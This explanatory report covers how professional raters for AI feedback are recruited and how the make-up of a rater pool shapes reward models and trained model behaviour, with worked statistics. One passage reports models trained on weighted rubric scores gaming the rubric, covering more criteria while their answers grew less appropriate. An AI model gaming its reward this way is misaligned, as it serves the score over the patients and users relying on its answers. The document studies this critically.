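# Who supplies expert feedback to AI systems: how professional raters are selected and how well they represent their professions

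## What expert feedback is, and what a representative pool would represent

Expert feedback is the judgement of doctors, lawyers, accountants and other professionals on an AI system's answers, which developers use to train or test the system. Developers need it wherever they have no answer key. A computer can check a sum or run code, but developers rely on a paediatrician to judge whether a reply to a worried parent was safe, complete and cautious enough. The professionals who supply a developer with these judgements are its *expert annotator pool*. A pool is usually tiny compared with its profession, even though the finished model can have an enormous audience. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites an OpenAI figure of more than 40 million people a day who ask ChatGPT health questions.

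Most of the published evidence comes from medicine, so findings about "experts" are usually findings about physicians, and applying them to law or finance requires inference.

### How a professional's judgement gets into a model

The standard form of feedback is the *pairwise preference*, in which a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Google trained its medical dialogue system AMIE partly on such choices. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) lists a dataset that includes 470 of them. For each one, a human rater read a short case description and a generated conversation up to the patient's last message, then chose between two possible replies. Developers use such choices to train a *reward model*, a second model that learns to give higher scores to the kind of answer raters preferred. They then use those scores to train the main model.

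Raters who only pick the better answer don't have to agree on what "4 out of 5" means, which *ProMedical* (2026) counts as the method's advantage over scoring answers one at a time. But their choice doesn't record how much better the answer was, or why. The label is the same whether a doctor preferred a reply for its caution or for its clear wording. Some of AMIE's training pairs were labeled without a comparison. When an expert had written one of the two replies, the developers counted it as the better one by default.

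A rubric breaks the judgement into parts called *rubric criteria*, each a checkable statement that adds or subtracts points if the answer meets it. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, uses criteria written by physicians, with weights from −10 to +10. For a patient with crushing chest pain, one criterion might give an answer 10 points for telling her to call an ambulance, and another might give it 3 points for asking how long the pain has lasted. Professional judgement can enter in choosing the criteria, setting their weights, and deciding whether an answer meets each one.

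The weights given to criteria are easy to overlook, but they affect which answers score highest. Suppose that advice to call an ambulance is worth 10 points and four lesser criteria are worth 3 points each. An answer that omits this advice but meets the other four criteria scores 12, while an answer that says only "call an ambulance" scores 10. Models learned to exploit this kind of scoring in the experiments of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026). Models trained on a weighted sum covered more and more criteria, but the appropriateness of their answers, measured on physician criteria kept out of the training, fell below that of the untrained model. *ConRub-Med* (2026) gives all its criteria equal weight, so experts can't use the weights to show which criteria matter most.

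Developers also use language models to do some of the experts' work. For *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), language models wrote 7 to 20 criteria per question from a reference answer and sorted them into Essential, Important, Optional and Pitfall, because rubrics by human annotators were scarce. In *ClinAlign* (2026), GPT-5.1 drafted the rubrics and physicians refined them. The professionals whose judgement shapes the rubrics in such a project may be the ones who corrected a draft, or whoever wrote the reference answers years earlier for another purpose. *ConRub-Med* cites a benchmark that found a persistent gap between expert rubrics and model-written ones, so the substitution is not harmless.

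Developers can also infer experts' priorities from records of their decisions instead of asking for their opinions. In healthcare, they can use *inverse reinforcement learning* to infer a reward from hospital treatment records, meaning a set of priorities under which the clinicians' decisions would have been the best available. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an example from intensive care, where researchers wanted to learn when to take patients off a ventilator and how much sedative to give. They wrote the reward as a sum of three terms, one for vital signs and two for ventilation, with seven parameters that set the trade-offs, and estimated those parameters from the treatment records.

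One problem with this method is that many different rewards can fit the same behaviour. A doctor who leaves a patient on the ventilator overnight may fear a relapse, or may have no colleague free to watch the patient once it is removed. The method also assumes that the recorded care was close to the best possible. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) explains that variants that compare whole courses of treatment relax this assumption and can learn from imperfect care.

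*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes a mixture of records and preferences. Software recommends a treatment, the clinician accepts, rejects or changes the recommendation, and each response becomes a preference pair. Pairs from more capable clinicians get more weight, and on a new platform the first estimates of capability come from credentials, years of experience and specialty training. A scheme like this does not recruit raters, so the pool consists of whichever clinicians were on duty.

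### Questions of fact and questions of judgement

A doctor might have to judge whether a dose of a drug is toxic for a patient, and whether the patient should go to hospital tonight or wait and see how he is in the morning. Pharmacology, the patient's weight and the state of his kidneys determine the answer to the first question. Doctors can get it wrong, but there is a correct answer, and two competent groups of raters should both reach it.

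People who agree on the facts can still answer the question about the hospital differently, because the answer depends on how many needless admissions a doctor will accept to catch one heart attack. A *professional norm* is a shared judgement of this kind about what should be done when the facts alone do not decide it.

Norwegian records show how much doctors can differ on this decision. Blinkenberg, Hetlevik and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of variation in out-of-hours doctors' referral practices*, followed 5,552 doctors through about 2.6 million evening, night and weekend consultations. They compared each doctor with others in the same municipality and sorted them into four equal groups. The most cautious group sent 149 patients to hospital per 1,000 consultations, and the least cautious sent 65. Patients who saw the most cautious doctors were more likely to be admitted and discharged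 with a diagnosis of only dizziness, but also more likely to be admitted with a heart attack that needed treatment. Among patients not sent to hospital, deaths within 30 days did not differ between the groups. The researchers think the less cautious doctors probably overlooked some critical conditions. The figures cannot show which group was right, because that depends on how much weight to give a missed diagnosis compared with an unnecessary hospital stay.

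Doctors' traits predicted their decisions, which is the more awkward result for a developer who recruits raters. Doctors under 30 referred 118 patients per 1,000 consultations, and doctors aged 60 or over referred 82. After adjustment for age, experience and the patients they saw, women were a third more likely than men to be in the most cautious group rather than the least cautious one. These were decisions about real patients, and the study did not show that the same doctors would rate a chatbot's advice along the same lines. If they did, a model trained on younger doctors' ratings would send more people to hospital than one trained on older doctors' ratings. A British study, *Variation in general practice referral rate to acute medicine services*, likewise suggests that clinicians' differing thresholds for risk account for part of the variation in referrals, along with patients' expectations.

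Much of what medical raters judge seems to be normative in this sense. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models sort 74 HealthBench criteria into factual, procedural and normative ones, and the majority vote classed 70.3% as normative. That proportion is rough, because the models agreed only moderately and their individual figures ranged from 71% to 91%. Physicians disagreed more often where a criterion used normative language, but the effect was very small. The criterion's wording, together with the length of the criterion and the answer, explained about 1% of the variation in disagreement.

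That result limits what can be claimed for the distinction but does not rule it out. Random disagreement among doctors averages out as a pool grows. A pool becomes biased when disagreement follows a trait on which its members differ from their colleagues. Counting how often two raters disagree cannot distinguish the two cases.

The form of the question also affects the answers raters give. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) showed online crowd workers pictures of clothes, meals and dogs, as well as forum comments. Some participants said whether certain features were present, such as high sugar in a meal. Others read a rule against those features and said whether the picture or comment broke it. The two sets of answers should logically have matched, but people found fewer violations when they judged the rule directly, by 15 to 20 percentage points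 for meals and dogs. Models trained on the factual answers then predicted violations where human judges found none. The participants were not professionals and the rules were invented, so the size of the gap may not carry over to medicine. Still, a developer who asks physicians only whether an answer mentions the emergency department, and then decides alone whether it should have, could reach a different verdict than the physicians would.

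### Who is in the pool, and who is missing

Survey researchers have terms for the ways a group of respondents can fail to represent a larger one. The *target population* is the group they want to draw conclusions about, and the *sampling frame* is the part of that group they can reach. A gap between the two is an error of *coverage*. *Digital trace data collection through data donation* (2020) gives the example of a study of Dutch adolescents that recruits through high schools, where adolescents who have left school have no chance of selection. For a pool of medical raters, the target population might be all practising family doctors in a country, and the frame might be those who hold an account with a particular staffing platform.

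*Self-selection* then narrows the group further, sometimes twice. People first choose whether to join a platform, a problem that *TED-On* (2019) describes for researchers who treat Twitter users as if they were voters. Those who join then choose whether to respond to each request. A family doctor with a full surgery and small children may never see the advertisement for rating work, or may see it and decline. When the people in the pool differ systematically from the target population, the resulting error is *selection bias*.

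A *stratum* is a subgroup of raters who share a recorded trait, such as country, specialty or type of workplace. The statistician Jerzy Neyman helped to establish stratified sampling in 1934 as a way to build known group differences into a random sample (Chasalow and Levy, 2021, *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*). Some raters also do much more work than others. Suppose a pool has 80 family doctors and 20 hospital doctors, and the hospital doctors, who have more free time, supply 60 of every 100 judgements. They make up 20% of the people, but their *label share*, the fraction of all judgements that comes from them, is 60%, and a model learns from the judgements. A project's total headcount can also overstate how many raters contributed to a particular dataset. HealthBench drew on 262 physicians, but only 186 of them supplied the 60,896 judgements in the dataset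 that compares physicians' grading.

### What a pool might stand for

All these terms require a target, and the word "representative" does not specify one. Chasalow and Levy trace its uses from "typical" to "in the same proportions" to "inclusive", and describe a long political dispute over whether to choose representatives for their likeness to other people or for their knowledge. Applied to a pool of professional raters, the word could mean at least three things.

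A pool can represent the profession as it practises. The right answer to the hospital question is then the spread of answers that all working doctors would give, both anxious and relaxed, and a good pool has the same mix of doctors as the profession.

The pool can instead represent the best available practice, meaning the judgement that doctors would reach if they had the current evidence and enough time to weigh it. A developer would then look for raters whose judgements prove sound when checked against outcomes, whether or not those raters resemble their average colleague. Survey terms fit this aim loosely, because best practice is not a population that anyone can sample.

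The pool can also represent the people affected by the decisions, such as a patient with chest pain who is kept in hospital overnight or sent home, and the patient's family. Professionals can act only as proxies for these people, and a pool that is representative of the medical profession may be a poor proxy for its patients.

Developers can switch from one reading to another without noticing. *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care* (2024) applied inverse reinforcement learning to the treatment of dangerously low blood pressure, removed the decisions that departed from what most clinicians would have done, and learned the reward again. Measured by that reward, treatment improved for all patients, and more for Black patients than for White ones, which suggests that the original records contained more poor decisions about Black patients. The cleaned records are closer to good practice than the originals,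 but they were still judged against the clinicians' consensus, so a mistake that most of the profession makes would remain. An auditor has to know which target the developer intended before calling a pool skewed.

### Why size and credentials are not enough

In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* polled ten million people about the coming presidential election and got the result wrong because its sampling frame was skewed; *balance* (2023) calls it the classic case of a coverage error. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of Americans who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week was 17 percentage points too high by May 2021, while a panel of about 1,000 people, whom a polling firm had recruited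 by post from a list of home addresses, stayed close to the official counts. The Facebook survey's estimate of the vaccination rate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of ten people. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* also found that the larger survey was less accurate in India, with an average error of 37% for a survey of about 25,000 people and 14% for one of about 2,700.

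Bradley and colleagues explain the failure with an identity for the error of a sample average:

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

N is the size of the population and n the size of the sample. σ measures how much answers vary across the population, and ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person is in the sample. Random sampling keeps ρ near zero. In a hypothetical country with 100,000 family doctors, half would send a certain patient to hospital. If a pool contains 1,000 of these doctors and ρ is only 0.02, the error is 0.02 × √99 × 0.5, or about 10 percentage points, so about 60% of the pool would send the patient to hospital, compared with 50% of the profession. A random sample of 25 doctors would have about the same error on average.

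The Facebook survey's team objected in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that no single number can measure how fit a survey is for every purpose, and that theirs served to track trends and direct resources. The general point is fair, since a developer might still learn reliably from an unrepresentative pool of raters which of two versions of a model gets more drug doses right. But Bradley and colleagues had found that the survey misjudged the trend in vaccination, with its error growing from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May.

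Selecting raters for their credentials creates a different problem, because it deliberately makes the pool unlike the profession. From the 1860s, the United States Department of Agriculture relied on volunteer crop reporters, whom it valued for their unusually good judgement of their own and their neighbours' harvests. According to Chasalow and Levy, the department began in the 1920s to ask farmers only about their own farms, and the qualities it had valued in the reporters became an obstacle because exceptional farmers did not represent ordinary ones well.

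Selecting raters by qualification can also select for other traits unnoticed. Norwegian doctors with a specialist qualification in general practice were less likely than others to be among the cautious referrers, but most of that difference disappeared once Blinkenberg and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and experience. A developer who admitted only specialists would have picked an older, more experienced group, with that group's referral habits.

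Readers often cannot check for any of this. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 machine-learning papers that invoked experts or non-experts and found that 51 gave no explicit criteria for expertise. Papers that did give a basis mostly used education or profession, which shows that the raters were qualified but gives little information about which of their qualified colleagues they resembled.

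A developer's own tests may not reveal the problem either. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran simulations with offensive-language data. They found that unrepresentative pools had little effect on a model's accuracy but damaged its calibration, the match between the probabilities it gives and the proportions in the population. So a model could pick the majority answer on the hospital question and still be badly wrong about how many doctors would disagree.

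## How expert raters are recruited, according to papers and press reports

Developers find professional raters through hospitals and law firms, their own networks of advisers, and companies that supply experts by the hour. Many projects combine these routes. Each route reaches some professionals more easily than others, and entry requirements, pay and tests then narrow the group. Some papers list every rater's specialty and workload, while others give little more than a headcount.

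### OpenAI's physicians

HealthBench has the best-known pool in medicine. Its 262 physicians "have practiced in 60 countries", according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. In the same article, Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, described them as being "from 60 countries", with 49 languages and 26 specialties between them. These descriptions differ because a doctor who trained in Lagos, worked in London and now practises in Boston has practised in three countries, but today works with American drugs, referral rules and hospitals.

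Neither description gives each country's share of the labels. If the physicians were spread evenly, each of the 60 countries would have four or five. But the same totals would also fit a pool in which 203 physicians had practised only in the United States and 59 others had each practised in a different country outside it, which would mean 77% of the pool shared a single health system. The real distribution may be far more even, but readers can't tell from the number of countries alone.

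Becker's, in *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI*, named 13 contributors from US health systems, including Mass General Brigham, Mount Sinai, Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco. Five of the 13 worked in California and three in New York State. Becker's covers American hospital management and listed only doctors at health systems, so the list can't show what proportion of all contributors were American, or how OpenAI found these 13. Most of them belonged to big teaching centres, the kind of workplace that recruiting through hospital and university contacts tends to reach, where specialists and scanners are close at hand. A doctor working alone in a rural practice has fewer resources, and may judge differently which patients can be treated at home and which need to go to hospital.

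OpenAI has also used some physicians more than once. About 260 physicians helped to develop ChatGPT Health, the company's health platform, and a spokesperson told Becker's in January 2026 that many of them had taken part in HealthBench. Reusing experienced raters is efficient, but the overlap makes HealthBench a weaker check on ChatGPT Health. If these physicians are more cautious than their profession, their feedback may make the product more cautious, and that caution will then raise its benchmark score.

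For HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark of clinical work, physicians wrote the conversations and scored the answers. OpenAI released it together with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of its chatbot for medical staff. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* mostly gives numbers of judgements. Physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 model responses. Before the launch they tested 6,924 conversations and, according to OpenAI, rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. The article describes the people behind the product only as "hundreds of medical advisors". A few very active doctors can produce many reviews, so these totals don't show how many different views they include.

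OpenAI offers ChatGPT for Clinicians to physicians, pharmacists, physician assistants and nurses with advanced qualifications, but the reported ratings came from physicians. A pharmacist might mark down an answer for ignoring a drug interaction that a physician would consider minor.

The choice of physicians also affects OpenAI's comparison of its model with doctors. On HealthBench Professional, physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7, while GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in the clinicians' product. OpenAI chose hard cases for the test, and about a third came from doctors' attempts to expose weaknesses in the models. The result extends to doctors in general only if these physicians answered roughly as their colleagues would have.

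### A platform panel of ten

Researchers without a network of doctors can hire them through a company. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models' advice to patients, recruited ten physicians through Centaur Labs, a commercial annotation platform. For each case, the physicians said whether the patient should manage at home, whether the patient should come in, and whether to arrange a test, referral or other resource.

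A table in the paper lists each physician's region, specialty, years of experience and number of annotations, which makes its pool much easier to examine than HealthBench's. Seven of the ten physicians practised in the United States. Nine physicians supplied 736 annotations each and the tenth supplied 732, so the US physicians supplied 70% of the annotations, the same as their share of the pool.

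The table also shows that all seven Americans worked in family or internal medicine, while the other three physicians worked in emergency medicine, paediatrics and oncology. If those three had sent patients to hospital more readily, it would have been unclear whether their country or their specialty was the reason. Every physician had between 8 and 16 years of experience, so the panel probably had no doctors under 30 or over 60, the age groups whose referral rates differed so much in the Norwegian records.

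These details affect how to read the study's main finding, that models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did. The researchers counted care as unnecessary when at least two of the three physicians who read the case thought so. A more cautious panel would have counted some of those recommendations as sensible. The panel's threshold matters less for another finding, that several models often changed their advice when the patient merely sounded more anxious or more emphatic. The researchers repeated that analysis on the cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same, and most of the models still changed their recommendations.

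### Fifty-one lawyers from two sources

The best-documented legal pool combines volunteers and platform workers. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers for *JudgmentBench*, which compares two ways of grading AI-written legal work. Eleven worked at two large US law firms and took part through the firms' *pro bono* (unpaid public-interest) programmes. The other 40 came through Snorkel AI, a company that supplies data and expert annotators to AI developers. The lawyers had 3 to 35 years of experience, with a median of 10, and nearly six in ten were senior associates, counsel or partners. About 71% practised litigation and 63% handled transactions; some did both.

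The headcount exaggerates the part that the large firms played. Yang and colleagues estimated what the lawyers' time was worth, at $1,000 an hour for the large-firm lawyers and $125 for those from Snorkel. They put the total for 242.25 hours at $48,500. If x is the number of hours from the large firms, then

1,000x + 125(242.25 − x) = 48,500

which gives an x of about 21. The large-firm lawyers were 22% of the people but gave only about 9% of the time. Their label share could be somewhat higher if they worked faster, but it is unlikely to be anywhere near 22%.

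Large firms had more influence over what the raters saw. Former lawyers from big commercial firms wrote the 30 tasks, which came from Harvey, a legal AI company. The tasks include summarising a client's obligations before a merger closes and answering arguments in a brief. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out criminal, family and immigration law. A lawyer with more than 30 years of experience in transactions also checked whether the differences in quality between the test answers were realistic, and the researchers changed the format in response to the feedback. An eviction lawyer could have joined this pool through Snorkel, but she would have been judging work she seldom does, to a standard that commercial lawyers had set.

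### Panels of three

Some benchmarks depend on very few raters. For *Med-RewardBench*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited three general practitioners with four to five years of clinical experience. They were shown pairs of AI answers to questions about medical images, in 1,026 cases from 13 organ systems and 8 clinical departments, and picked the better answer on six dimensions, including accuracy, relevance and creativity. The images included X-rays and scans as well as microscope images of tissue, which general practitioners rarely interpret themselves. A panel of medical professionals had checked the questions beforehand.

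Ding and colleagues used majority voting to settle uncertain cases. That protects against one doctor's slip, but it does little to protect against an unusual panel. Suppose that 30% of all general practitioners would prefer the bolder of two answers. The chance that at least two of three doctors picked at random belong to this minority is

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

So more than one panel in five would record the minority's preference as the correct one. Adding cases would not help, because the same three doctors judge all of them.

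The paper reports that in a sample of 84 uncertain cases, at least two of the three doctors agreed on every answer. This is uninformative, because when three people choose between two options, at least two of them have to agree. The paper also reports that all three agreed completely on most of the dimensions, which is better evidence that they were applying a common standard, but can't show whether other doctors share it.

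### Prestigious employers

Benchmarks of finance and law often present their experts' careers as a sign of quality. For *GDPval*, a test of work tasks from 44 occupations, OpenAI required at least four years in the occupation and looked for promotions and management responsibility (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The experts had 14 years of experience on average. *The AI Productivity Index* (Vidgen and colleagues, 2025), which presents Mercor's benchmark of banking, consulting, legal and medical tasks, describes its experts' experience as "top-tier" and gives investment bankers from Goldman Sachs as the example. This description also advertises Mercor's business, which is recruiting such professionals for AI developers.

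Scale AI put more weight on qualifications for *PRBench* (2025), its benchmark for finance and law. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues recruited 182 professionals who had a law degree, a chartered financial analyst's qualification or at least six years of experience. They report that the tasks span 114 countries, but this figure has the same weakness as HealthBench's 60. It counts the countries the questions are about, and an American lawyer can write a question about Brazil.

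Whether a preference for elite employers is a fault depends on what the pool of raters is meant to represent. A developer who wants the best available practice has some reason to recruit people whom demanding employers have hired and promoted. But employers also differ in the type of client they serve. A banker at Goldman Sachs advises large companies that can pay for a long analysis and absorb a loss. An adviser to a family business may prefer a shorter answer with a more cautious recommendation, and be right for that client. A model trained only on the banker's feedback would give the family business advice based on a large company's priorities.

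These papers do not establish that elite professionals judge AI answers differently from ordinary professionals. JudgmentBench gives a small hint that seniority can matter. Its lawyers were better at ranking answers in the intended order of quality when they compared them in pairs than when they scored each with a rubric. This advantage appeared at every level of experience but was smallest among the most senior lawyers.

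### How selection accumulates

A professional's judgement reaches a model only if she is eligible, hears about the work, accepts the pay, passes any test and keeps working. A bias too small to look alarming at any one of these stages can compound into a large one. Suppose that half of all family doctors are cautious, and that cautious doctors are 20% more likely than the others to get through each of the five stages. They would then be 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, times as likely as the others to end up in the pool, and would make up 71% of it.

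An eligibility rule such as a minimum of four years in practice excludes newly qualified professionals, who may be more cautious than their older colleagues, as the Norwegian referral records suggest. Readers can account for this only if a paper states its eligibility rule, and many of the papers in Díaz and Smith's review did not.

The recruiter's network then determines who hears about the work. A lawyer who practises alone never receives an invitation sent to a firm's *pro bono* programme. Mercor pays bonuses to people who refer other candidates, which quickly finds more cardiologists or tax lawyers. But people mostly know colleagues who trained or worked where they did, so if the first 20 recruits come from two teaching hospitals, many of the next 20 will too.

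Pay affects which experts accept. Gourabathina and colleagues paid US physicians $200 an hour and three doctors identified only as "Non-US" $125. Depending on the country, $125 may be several times a doctor's usual hourly income or less than it. If it was several times more, the offer would attract almost anyone, but if it was less, it would attract mainly people with spare time or a special interest in AI. A reader can't tell which situation applied because the paper doesn't say where the three doctors were from. In JudgmentBench, the researchers valued an hour of a large-firm lawyer's time at eight times an hour from Snorkel. Those were estimates, not wages, but the gap suggests why a platform would struggle to hire such lawyers and why the researchers approached the firms directly.

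Entrance tests meant to remove careless or unqualified raters can also remove competent ones who disagree with the recruiter. In an early example, OpenAI used about 40 contractors, who did not all belong to one profession, to help train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers. The researchers measured how often each candidate's choices matched their own, using 75% agreement as a rough cutoff on both tasks. They also graded candidates' written replies to sensitive requests and asked candidates which cultural groups' sensitivities they felt able to recognise.

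In medicine, such a cutoff could reject the better-informed of two doctors because she is less cautious than the recruiter. Suppose a test has 12 questions about facts, such as safe doses, and eight about judgement, such as whether to send a patient to hospital tonight, and a cautious recruiter wrote the answer key. One doctor gets every fact right but differs from the recruiter on six of the judgement questions. She matches the key on 14 of 20, or 70%, and fails. Another doctor gets three facts wrong but agrees with the recruiter on all the judgement questions. He matches on 17, or 85%, and passes.

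The screening test for InstructGPT's labellers doesn't seem to have made opinion in the pool noticeably more uniform. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a separate group from the same suppliers without screening them. The unscreened labellers agreed with one another 77% of the time and the screened ones 73%, and both groups preferred InstructGPT's answers at similar rates. The same may not be true of professionals who judge harder material. JudgmentBench's lawyers sided with the majority of their colleagues in only 66% of comparisons, though they were usually reading different versions of the answers. A 75% cutoff on such judgements could have excluded many of them.

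Training can have a similar effect on raters who have been accepted. Centaur Labs' physicians first saw three worked examples from the researchers, with the expected answers and the reasoning. In one, a 19-year-old with low iron asks why she never bruises, and the expected answer is that she needs no appointment and no tests. Doctors learn the task from this example, but those who would have ordered a blood test also learn that the researchers consider it excessive.

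Finally, the people who stay longest contribute the most. Each JudgmentBench lawyer had a queue of 30 tasks, could skip any outside their expertise, and completed about 20 on average. By the estimate above, the large-firm lawyers each gave a little under two hours and those from Snorkel about five and a half. The researchers later invited lawyers back for an experiment on length, because the better answers in the original study had nearly always been longer. When the researchers made the weaker answer the longer one, the share of choices favoring the better answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. This is important evidence that length had influenced the lawyers' choices, but it comes from only the 12 who returned, fewer than a quarter of the pool.

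### When a model supplies the first judgement

Some projects now give professionals a smaller role, checking judgements that software has already made. For *LegalRewardBench*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,331 preference pairs this way to test reward models on Chinese-language legal questions. Annotators with a legal background first wrote a rubric for each question from a reference answer. About 30 language models then answered the questions. The researchers used fixed rules to score tasks with a checkable result, such as predicting a criminal sentence. A commercial language model scored the other answers against the rubric. The researchers then paired answers whose scores differed clearly, and a human annotator checked each pair.

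The researchers kept a pair only if the annotator agreed with the automatic preference. If the annotator preferred the lower-scoring answer, they removed the pair rather than reversing the label. The remaining labels are more dependable because a person confirmed each automatic preference. However, the benchmark has no cases in which a lawyer disagreed with the automatic preference, and those cases would best show whether a reward model has learned lawyers' preferences or another model's. Screening raters with an agreement test before they start has a similar effect, but it excludes people rather than individual judgements.

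JudgmentBench indicates how much could be lost if models replaced the lawyers altogether. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 make the same pairwise comparisons as the lawyers and used the results to rank the three levels of quality in each task. The average correlation between the model's ranking and the lawyers' was 0.375, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. For the smaller GPT-5.4-mini it was 0.611. These correlations are crude because, with only three items to rank, one swap changes them a great deal. Even so, two models from the same company differed widely in how closely they matched the lawyers, so the choice of model can also skew a pool under the newer practice of taking labels from a model.

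## How the make-up of a pool enters the learned reward

When professionals disagree about which of two answers is better, a reward model still gives each answer a single score. The standard training method pools everyone's judgements and ignores who made them, so the model fits an average rater. *PEBS* (2026) points out that this average rater doesn't correspond to any individual. The average depends on how many judgements each group supplied, and a short calculation shows that an unbalanced pool can reverse the advice a trained model gives.

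### From choices to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links comparisons to scores. Each answer has a score r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

where d is the gap between the scores, r_A − r_B. If the gap is zero, raters split evenly. If it is 1, about 73% of them choose A.

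Training works backwards from the choices to the gap. The developer knows the fraction p of judgements that favoured A and looks for the gap that makes those judgements most probable. If q is the probability that the formula gives to A, the developer minimises

loss = −p log(q) − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The slope of this loss, as the gap changes, is q − p. The loss is therefore lowest when q equals p, which means that the model predicts exactly the split found among the raters. Solving for the gap gives

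d = log(p / (1 − p))

Statisticians call this the log-odds of p. It is positive if most judgements favoured A and negative if most favoured B.

The derivation uses only the judgements collected and makes no reference to the profession. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, prove that training recovers the true reward if the Bradley-Terry model holds and the data follow the true distribution of comparisons. They add that a labelling team may not represent the range of human preferences. In that case, even training that works well recovers the team's preferences.

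### Specialists and community doctors

Suppose a patient describes a symptom that is probably harmless, and raters compare two replies, "refer now" and "wait and see". Hospital specialists prefer "refer now" 80% of the time, and community doctors 30%. These figures are invented, but the Norwegian referral records suggest that doctors can differ greatly.

If specialists supply 80% of the judgements, the pooled preference for "refer now" is

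0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70

and the reward gap is log(0.70 / 0.30), or +0.85. Now suppose that specialists make up only 30% of the profession. A pool with the same mix would give

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45

and a gap of log(0.45 / 0.55), or −0.20. The professional norm that the model learns has reversed, although no doctor has changed their mind and nobody has made a mistake. The tipping point is a pool in which 40% of the judgements come from specialists. (Weighting each group's judgements by its share of the profession would bring the first pool back to 0.45.)

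*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) defines the pooled preference as the plain average of the annotators' individual probabilities, which is right if everyone judges equally often. If some judge more than others, each group counts in proportion to its share of the labels. In the earlier example, hospital doctors were 20% of the pool but supplied 60% of the judgements. There, 60% of all judgements favour "refer now", but weighting by headcount would give 40% and so predict the wrong norm.

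Even when each group supplies the right share of labels, a pool can mislead the model if one group answers less reliably. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the method, describes models that give each annotator a parameter for how closely their choices follow the underlying reward. Suppose the community doctors find the rating software confusing and pick at random half the time. They then appear to prefer "refer now" 40% of the time instead of 30%. In a pool that matches the profession's mix, the pooled preference rises from 45% to 52%, and the model learns to refer.

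The developer can't discover any of this from the pooled choices. A 70% rate for "refer now" could come from the mixture above, or from a uniform group of doctors who each choose it seven times in ten. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more answers.

The mix of labels can strongly affect a reward model, as an experiment with real data shows. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some raters had chosen the more helpful of two replies and others the more harmless one. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then tested all three on pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving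 harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful reply higher in 52.4% of pairs, the one trained on harmlessness in 3.7%, and the combined one in 25.1%. The raters had received different instructions, so this is not a comparison of professional groups. But the reward model had no information about those instructions, just as it would have none about whether a doctor works in a hospital.

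### How training amplifies a majority

A reward gap of 0.85 between two responses means that three in ten of the pool's judgements favoured the lower-scored one. The finished model's outputs can show much less of that disagreement.

Developers train the main model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, multiplied by a coefficient β. The best possible solution has a simple form for two answers:

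odds after training = odds before training × exp(d / β)

A small β weakens the penalty and strengthens the effect of the reward. If the starting model is neutral, the odds before training are 1 to 1. With β at 0.1 and a gap of 0.85, training raises the odds in favour of "refer now" to nearly 4,800 to 1. The gap is the logarithm of the pool's odds, 7 to 3, so dividing it by 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power.

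The table below gives the result for different pools, with the same β and a neutral starting model.

| Specialists' label share | Judgements for "refer now" | Reward gap | Trained model says "refer now" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | +0.85 | 99.98% |
| 60% | 60% | +0.41 | 98% |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 30% | 45% | −0.20 | 12% |
| 20% | 40% | −0.41 | 2% |

Raising the share of specialists in the pool from 30% to 60% changes the pooled preference by 15 percentage points and the model's behaviour by 86. Most of the damage from a skewed pool therefore occurs on questions where the profession is closely divided, because a small shift can change which side has the majority. Even a representative pool doesn't guarantee a representative model. In the table, the profession is split 45 to 55, but a model trained on a perfect sample of it would advise referral only 12% of the time.

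Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this *preference collapse*. In their calculations with β at 0.1, a preference above 70% in the reward model becomes a probability above 99% in the trained language model. They also cite earlier research in which language models often gave more than 99% probability to the dominant opinion.

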